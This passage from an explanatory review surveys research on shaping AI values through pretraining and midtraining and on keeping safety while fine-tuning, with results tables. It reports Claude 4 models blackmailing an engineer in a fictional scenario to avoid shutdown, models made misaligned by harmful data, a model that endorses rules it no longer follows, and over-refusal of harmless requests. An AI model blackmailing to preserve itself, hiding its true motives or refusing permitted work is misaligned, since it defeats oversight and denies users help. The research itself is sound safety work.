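The low rate on new scenarios suggests that the model learned more than answers to particular questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a rate of 51% looks more like no clear preference than malice. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, perhaps because many of the added documents show an AI considering the wrong action and explain why the AI rejects it.

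Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million conversations followed by DPO. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents still chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

However, 34% is a fairly weak baseline. On the new scenarios, with the same prompt, the model with aligned documents scored 7.1%, while two models of about the same size without this treatment, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, scored 3.7% and 10.1%. A developer with a stronger training process might therefore gain less.

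Models trained on the documents also scored slightly lower on average across seven tests of ability, at 45% compared with 49%. The drop was larger on a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so the researchers trained each version only once, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Does an earlier start make values last longer?

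Tice and colleagues also tried adding the aligned documents late, to one model only during midtraining and to another only in an extra billion-token stage at the end. Each model received about 500 million tokens of them, a tenth of what the original model had seen during pretraining alone. The table shows misaligned choices on new scenarios after post-training, without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

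| When the model received the documents | Misaligned choices (%) | Average ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9.6 | 45 |
| Midtraining only | 21.6 | 47 |
| Extra stage at the end | 12.6 | 47 |

Training on the documents throughout worked best, but the extra stage came close with far less data. The midtraining version did worse than the extra-stage version, which was trained on the same amount later. This is evidence against the idea that an early start makes values last. Timing may not fully explain the difference, because the documents made up half of the text in the extra stage and only about 1% in midtraining. Still, the result is good news for developers, who can add the documents to an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

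The researchers then fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models' misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, whereas elasticity would predict a return to their pretraining levels. But this happened whatever the pretraining data had been, so the experiment doesn't show that values from pretraining are more durable than values from post-training. The fine-tuning was also mild, since the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining.

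None of the pretraining mixtures, however, consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model previously trained on billions of tokens about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

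### Larger models and more realistic tests

Multiple-choice questions about an AI's decisions closely resemble documents about an AI's decisions, so a model trained on such documents may answer the questions well but not behave as well in other situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

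On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were narrower than in the smaller models. In most conversation tests, the copies trained on aligned and on misaligned documents scored similarly, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

If documents about bad AI help as much as documents about good AI, the model can't simply be imitating what it has read. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training.

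Anthropic had more success with different documents. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. After some general chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, so the model generalised from quite different situations.

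Kutasov and colleagues think that showing a model the reasons for good behaviour matters more than showing it the actions. A story can explain why a character makes a choice, whereas an example of good behaviour may show only the choice. Their experiments with chat data support this. Training on examples that only avoided the bad action in similar scenarios cut misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also explained the model's ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%.

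To test whether the documents' effect would last, the researchers put versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions that had trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also promoted, so the experiment shows that the two methods work well together but doesn't show what would happen if they conflicted. The researchers do not expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

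### The Charter and the Coin

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict on purpose. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and gave the AI one of two motives, Charter or Coin. Under Charter, the AI follows fairness rules. A crew must have the necessary skill and speciality and must have completed fewer than three voyages that week. The AI then picks the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, using further rules to break ties. Under Coin, the AI maximises profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

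The two motives often lead to the same choice. In one example, five crews bid for a voyage with a difficulty of 4. Only one crew, Kest, has a skill rating that high, so an AI following the Charter would choose it. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next crew, so an AI motivated by Coin would choose it too. An observer couldn't infer the AI's motive from that choice. If the next crew charged 300 coins instead, the two motives would lead to different choices, and the observer could tell which one the AI had.

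Real training data can be ambiguous in the same way. A model that never lies in training may value honesty, or it may have learned only that lies get caught. Developers hope midtraining will lead the model to the right interpretation.

The researchers midtrained models on documents about AI dispatchers with one motive or the other, and a control model on unrelated text. After each model had general instruction-following training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 crew assignments. In the ambiguous condition, every assignment fit both motives. In the conflicting condition, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the two motives led to different assignments and the answer went against the motive taught in midtraining.

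The next table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, chose the Charter's crew when the motives disagreed.

| Midtraining | After ambiguous examples (%) | After 2% Coin examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million tokens about the Charter | 90 | 13 |
| 1 billion tokens about the Charter | 89 | 17 |
| Unrelated text | 37 | 5 |

The Charter documents raised the rate by 53 points over the control when fine-tuning was ambiguous, but by only 8 points with 164 conflicting examples. Five times as much midtraining added just 4 more points. The model also became more sensitive to price, choosing the Charter's crew less often as its cost rose.

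The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well and gave the model no reason to prefer either. All the examples that could distinguish the motives favoured Coin. Even so, those examples outweighed a very large number of documents. In another experiment, a balanced mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured each motive and the rest were ambiguous also removed most of the benefit of midtraining.

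Midtraining held up better in the opposite direction. A model midtrained on Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning and 46% of the time after 164 Charter examples. The control model chose it 9% of the time after the same examples, so the Coin documents had made the model substantially more resistant to them. But Baines and colleagues found no comparable resistance in their other models, and most of their results come from a single training run.

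### Endorsing a value without acting on it

The model that had switched to Coin still talked like a follower of the Charter. Baines and colleagues compared it with the version that had seen only ambiguous examples, and found that they differed only in the assignments they made. The two models did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter, and were about equally likely to recite its rules when asked how they would choose a crew. They also expressed similar support for following rules over making a profit, for instance when a fairness policy required giving the next order to one supplier but another was cheaper.

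The fine-tuning examples contained assignments but no discussion of values, which is probably why they changed how the model assigned crews but not how it talked about fairness. A developer who tested this model by interviewing it would conclude that its values had survived.

Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. In a related experiment, a reasoning model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word while narrowing down the crews, then chose the cheapest one anyway.

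The values a model endorses can still be informative about its behavior when nothing in its training works against them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution also blackmailed less. But their models answered differently depending on whether a question asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think, and so did even Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. A model may learn a character's values without fully adopting them as its own.

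### Rules that later training never demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they also hope that midtraining will cover what the fine-tuning examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this with seven of the Charter's rules. All seven appeared in the midtraining documents, but only five decided an assignment in the fine-tuning examples. This time, every example followed the Charter.

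The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without midtraining. Midtraining on the Charter made them follow the other two more often, but still not often enough for rules that matter. GLM-4.5-Air went from following them 19% of the time to 53%, and a Gemma model with 27 billion weights went from 26% to 37%.

Part of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two rules with general descriptions, the benefit shrank. They also trained a smaller Gemma model on documents without worked examples of any rule, followed by ambiguous fine-tuning. That model chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% with no documents.

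Fine-tuning on some rules can weaken others. In a second setting, the documents described an invented programming language called Python 4, in which, for example, every line ends with a double semicolon. The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 1,024 examples, mostly programs that used four of the language's rules. The model's use of those rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of four others, which it had learned only in midtraining, fell from 75% to 50%. The examples contained no instruction to abandon the other four.

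The method of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues took the weight changes from midtraining a Gemma 4 base model and added them to the finished version of the model. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, the resulting model chose the Charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 percentage points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. The midtrained model leaned slightly towards Coin before this training. Both motives earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning may have amplified that tendency.

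### Why the results differ

The encouraging and discouraging results are compatible because they involved different kinds of later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the models later learned general conversation, safety, multiple-choice questions and Python, none of which contradicted the documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning supported them. The Coin examples contradicted them, as did the bad advice that made the models in *Alignment Pretraining* misaligned. Early documents seem able to shape behavior that later training doesn't address, but they have much less influence once later training contradicts them.

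The share of later data that supports the documents also seems to matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues trained models first on documents explaining a specification of good behaviour, and then on examples of that behaviour. Baines and colleagues repeated experiments from that paper, but replaced some of the examples with ones that violated the specification. They measured how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct behaved badly as an agent.

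| Share of examples violating the specification | With the documents (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 44 |
| 2% | 31 | 65 |

In this experiment, the documents still halved misalignment when 2% of the examples contradicted them. Their effect was more resistant than in the Charter experiment, possibly because the remaining 98% of examples supported the documents rather than being neutral. However, when 20% of the examples violated the specification, the misalignment rate with the documents rose to 67%, about the same as for the original model.

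Baines and colleagues also checked whether documents really change what a model learns from later examples, or only add an effect of their own. They midtrained six models on documents linking a fondness for cream cheese to a broader value, either affordability or support for America. Some of the models then trained on examples that praised cream cheese. If T is the strength of the broader value, M the midtraining and A the later examples, the combined effect is

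T(with M and A) − T(A only) − T(M only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model expresses the value 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 30% with the documents alone, 25% with the examples alone and 50% with both. Using both then adds 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects (50 − 25 − 30 + 20). Seven of the 12 combinations of model and value showed a statistically significant positive effect, one of them only marginally. Documents can therefore shape what later examples teach, but they don't do so reliably.

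Even neutral training sometimes weakens a model's values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compassion for animals, training one copy on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on unrelated instructions. The table gives scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

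| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents had a large advantage at first, though they also supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage had almost disappeared. Both models' scores rose during the last 2,500 of those examples, so the unrelated data evidently improved performance on the test. The scores therefore don't measure exactly how much the models retained from the original training.

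Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of *Alignment Pretraining* because of the order of training. They added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice's group started from base models. The amount of data may also explain the difference, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, while even the late versions in *Alignment Pretraining* used 500 million. Some effects did last in their experiments. Models trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference survived later instruction training.

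### Preparing a model for bad data

If good examples don't protect a model from bad data later, developers could try teaching it in advance how to interpret that data. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, using a new token that stood for a kind of quarantine. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that misbehave in quarantine for research purposes and behave well everywhere else. Then they fine-tuned it on risky advice, using a prompt that placed the model in quarantine, and tested it without the token.

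The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had received the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Some versions of the training data also had a harmless feature, such as answers in German, and the models still picked that up. The documents therefore reduced how much risky behavior the model carried over into ordinary use without keeping it from learning the harmless features.

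The method didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts resembling those used in the fine-tuning brought back some of the misbehaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special midtraining, was better at preventing risky advice and about as good at preventing broader misalignment. Both methods work only if whoever does the later training cooperates, so neither protects a downloaded model from someone trying to corrupt it.

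## Preserving alignment while a model is adapted

Most companies that fine-tune a model want it to stay safe. They control the training, so they can use methods that would be useless against an attacker. They can add safety examples to the data, leave out the examples that weaken safety the most, restrict how the weights change, or repair the model afterwards.

### Replaying safety examples

A neural network forgets less of an old skill if training on a new one includes some of the old examples, a method called replay. Alssum and colleagues tested how well several versions of replay preserve a model's refusals. They aligned Llama-2-7B with 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that sounded harmful, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on a new task. They replayed five safety examples for every 100 task examples, or 250 for a task with 5,000.

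The most reliable version, dark experience replay (DER), also stores the raw scores that the aligned model gave to each possible next token. Fine-tuning then minimises

L = T + λ‖s − z‖²

Here T is the loss on the new task, z is the stored scores, s is the current model's scores on the same text, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the aligned model gave "Sorry" a score of 5 and "Sure" a score of 1, and fine-tuning moves them to 4 and 3. The penalty before weighting is 1² + 2², or 5, and training pushes both scores back toward their stored values.

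The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered and its percentage score on the new task.

| New task | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, DER | Task score, ordinary | Task score, DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0 | 0.5 | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Film reviews | 6.2 | 0.7 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Code | 46.4 | 0.5 | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| Mathematics, 10% harmful data | 76.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 | 20.8 |
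| Film reviews, 10% harmful data | 78.3 | 5.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| Code, 10% harmful data | 86.9 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 19.5 |

DER lowered performance on the new task by at most 2.8 points, though for mathematics that meant losing about a ninth of the correct answers. Mixing in refusals without the stored scores did nearly as well on the data with harmful examples, where 5.8% to 7.2% of answers were still harmful. Replay also needs few examples. On mathematics with 10% harmful data, cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's rate of harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

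The larger drawback may be needless refusals. After training on data with harmful examples, the DER models refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The study doesn't give the rate before fine-tuning, so replay may have preserved existing over-caution or added to it.

Another method, A-GEM, uses the safety examples only to correct each update. If the task gradient g conflicts with the safety gradient s, meaning that g · s is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

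g ← g − (g · s / ‖s‖²)s

With g = (1, −1) and s = (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0). A-GEM kept harmful answers below 2% when the training data was harmless, but they reached 16.6% on mathematics when 10% of the data was harmful. A likely reason is that A-GEM only tries to stop each step from making safety worse, while DER also pulls the model back after it has drifted.

### Choosing what to learn from

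A company adapting somebody else's model may have no safety examples to replay. Bach and colleagues developed a method that needs none, based on their finding that harmless examples with large gradients weaken refusals most. For each batch of training data, it works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average, which is about a third of them.
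2. Compute the length of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median length, keeping a number equal to a fifth of the batch.

The researchers fine-tuned each of three models on four subjects in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives percentages averaged over the stages of training.

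| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, random selection | Harmful answers, medium gradients | Task score, ordinary | Task score, medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Random selection also helped a little, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. The method doesn't reduce average task performance, but it adds 51% to the computation. It also fails to prevent a lot of the damage, since the original Qwen2.5 and Llama models answered only 2.1% and 3.2% of the harmful requests. The Llama result varied widely between stages and runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

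The largest gradients come mostly from very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, so selection may work less well for tasks like multiple-choice questions, where nearly every answer is short.

This is one of the few studies in this area that measured more than refusal. The models trained on medium gradients scored 3 to 4 points higher on a truthfulness test than models given ordinary fine-tuning.

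### Restricting the update

A trainer can also learn from all the data but limit what it changes. Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first few tokens does this for the model's answers. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, did it for the weights. For each layer, their method subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference, V, represents what alignment changed. Once LoRA training has finished, the method compares the update ΔW with a version limited to the directions in V:

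CΔW, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

If ΔW and CΔW point in similar directions, the layer keeps ΔW. If their similarity falls below a threshold, such as 0.35, CΔW replaces ΔW. Suppose alignment changed a layer in only one direction, and the update has a component of 1 in that direction and 4 at right angles to it. The similarity is 1/√17, or about 0.24, so the method discards the perpendicular component. If the component in the alignment direction were 3 instead of 1, the similarity would be 0.6 and the method would leave the update unchanged.

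The original tests trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, using 1,000 examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. The model's harmfulness rose from 1.06 to 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 1.30 by changing about 11% of the layers that the training had adjusted. The summaries scored 49.8 out of 100 with Safe LoRA, 50.7 without it, and 34 before this training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA reduced harmfulness from 1.65 to 1.27, close to the original 1.10, and lowered the summary score from 49.4 to 49.0.

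The explanation for these results is less convincing. The method's exact formula is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. For a square matrix, the inverse exists only if V is invertible, and the formula then equals the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. The faster formula above is not a true projection, because halving V would halve what remains of the update. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking updates. That would fit another test, in which Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 only on harmful examples and applied the method to every layer. The model ended up almost exactly as harmful and as good at conversation as it was before the training.

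Safe LoRA did much worse in Alssum and colleagues' tests. When 10% of the training data was harmful, their Llama-2 model still answered 24.4% of harmful requests after training on mathematics, 35.5% after code and 72.4% after film reviews. A different threshold might have helped, since *SafeMERGE* (2025) had to tune it for each model. But V also contains all the other changes that turned the base model into a chatbot, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no set of directions that served only safety.

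### Repairing a finished model

Organisations often download models that somebody else has fine-tuned, with no record of how. A single training example can sometimes restore refusals, but it means training every model again. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead made a patch that needs no training and fits any fine-tuned version of the same original model:

1. Run the original aligned model on harmful and harmless prompts, and record each layer's activations at the end of the prompt.
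2. Subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction v for each layer.
3. In the fine-tuned model, add ΔW = λv(vᵀW) to the weight matrices W that write each layer's output.

The patch multiplies the part of the output along v by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, an output of 2 in that direction becomes 2.4, and an output of −2 becomes −2.4. The patch can therefore amplify a weakened safety signal but can't restore one that is gone.

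The table gives average scores out of 100 for publicly available fine-tuned models, and higher scores are better. Safety is the share of harmful requests that a model did not fulfil, and acceptance is the share of harmless requests that it did not refuse.

| Original model (fine-tuned versions) | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: patched | Acceptance: fine-tuned → patched | General ability: fine-tuned → patched |
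|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

The fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-27B had lost 2.3 points of safety, and the patch restored more than that. In the two middle rows, the fine-tuned models were on average no less safe than the originals, so the patch had no loss to repair. Acceptance of harmless requests fell in all four groups, most in the largest model. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B versions did worse overall with the patch.

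Small gains here are weak evidence of improved safety. All three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of answers, and relying on one judge could turn a gain in safety into a loss. A version of Llama-3.2-1B whose refusals had been deliberately removed scored only 1.9 points below the original for safety, so the tests may be too insensitive for models this small. Han and Takahashi also did not test whether the patched models could still do the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

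### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The replay, selection and Safe LoRA experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to answer general knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 14.6 points without lowering its scores on the other tests.

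Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting mainly because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused similarly little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers before each pass through the data. Answers written only once, at the start, were not enough.

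*RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting increases with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task, and that on-policy training reaches the same performance with less divergence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between forgetting and divergence was only 0.52, so divergence is at best part of the explanation. The style of the training examples may also contribute. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) showed in a simplified mathematical model that even correct examples can cause forgetting if training also fits their style. This is consistent with the damage that Bach and colleagues traced to very short answers.

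On-policy data can improve replay too. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replayed a model's own outputs on earlier tasks. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average performance loss on those tasks from 13.9 points to 2.3 with a 1% replay budget. The experiments measured abilities, not safety.

There is less evidence on safety. Chen and colleagues average the results of five other tests, two of which measure safety, but they don't report those two separately. If the average change is zero, a loss of 10 points on both would require an average gain of almost 7 points on the other three, so a large loss is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

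Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested safety directly with 1,418 harmful prompts. Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code stayed about as safe as before, while two models trained by supervised fine-tuning became more harmful. But those two were public models trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the difference. Some of the reinforcement learning runs also started from base models, which had little alignment to lose.

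In their theory, reinforcement learning makes successful kinds of answer more likely, so the share of safe answers stays the same if safety and success are independent. For example, if half of a model's answers are correct, and 90% of both correct and incorrect answers are safe, then making 75% of the answers correct leaves 90% safe. If instead 80% of correct answers and all incorrect ones were safe, the same change would lower the safe share from 90% to 85%. The theory covers only the prompts used in training, so it can't predict how weights changed by training on mathematics problems will affect the model's response to a request for malware.

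*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that training models to reason improved their accuracy but worsened at least one aspect of trustworthiness. After supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, models refused 82.7% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%. A test that counted only harmful answers would miss this increase in refusals.

On-policy reinforcement learning probably weakens refusals less than supervised fine-tuning does, but confirming this will require matched runs of both methods, with refusals measured separately. The choice of reward also matters, since o3-mini became misaligned when OpenAI rewarded it for incorrect answers.

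### What these methods depend on

Every method here assumes that the person training the model wants to keep it aligned. Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguards can leave out the replay, skip the projection or detach the patch. Han and Takahashi warn that reversing the sign of their patch could weaken refusals, and they do not claim that it protects against people with access to the weights.

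Most of the methods also need a good reference for safe behaviour. Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from their own alignment dataset, which is close to the best case. Safe LoRA needs the base and aligned weights, and the patch needs the original aligned model. Sample selection needs none of these, but to know whether it worked, a team still needs tests that cover every effect it wants to keep.

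### A procedure for a team adapting a model

Suppose the software company from the Larch example wants to fine-tune Larch on 5,000 customer-support conversations. With invented numbers, it could proceed like this:

1. **Test the original.** Larch answers 10 of 500 harmful requests, refuses 20 of 500 harmless requests that sound harmful, and misleads the customer in 4 of 200 honesty tests. Some of the prompts should look like support tickets, in case bad behaviour appears only in that format. The company sets its limits now, at 20, 30 and 8.
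2. **Prepare the data.** The company removes harmful or misleading replies and adds 250 safety examples, including some harmless requests with helpful answers. None of them should appear in the tests.
3. **Train cautiously.** It uses LoRA with a modest learning rate, saves several checkpoints so that it can stop early, and repeats the run with different random seeds.
4. **Repeat every test on each checkpoint.** The last checkpoint resolves 82% of test tickets but answers 45 harmful requests. An earlier one resolves 80%, answers 14 and stays within the other limits, so the company chooses that one. A rise from 10 to 14 could easily be chance, but a rise to 45 could not.
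5. **Repair if necessary.** If no checkpoint passes, the company adds safety examples or tries a patch, then runs all the tests again, because a repair can increase needless refusals or damage the new skill.
6. **Test the version that customers will use.** If the company quantises or merges the model, it repeats the tests afterwards. It also keeps the results and a record of the training data for whoever adapts the model next.
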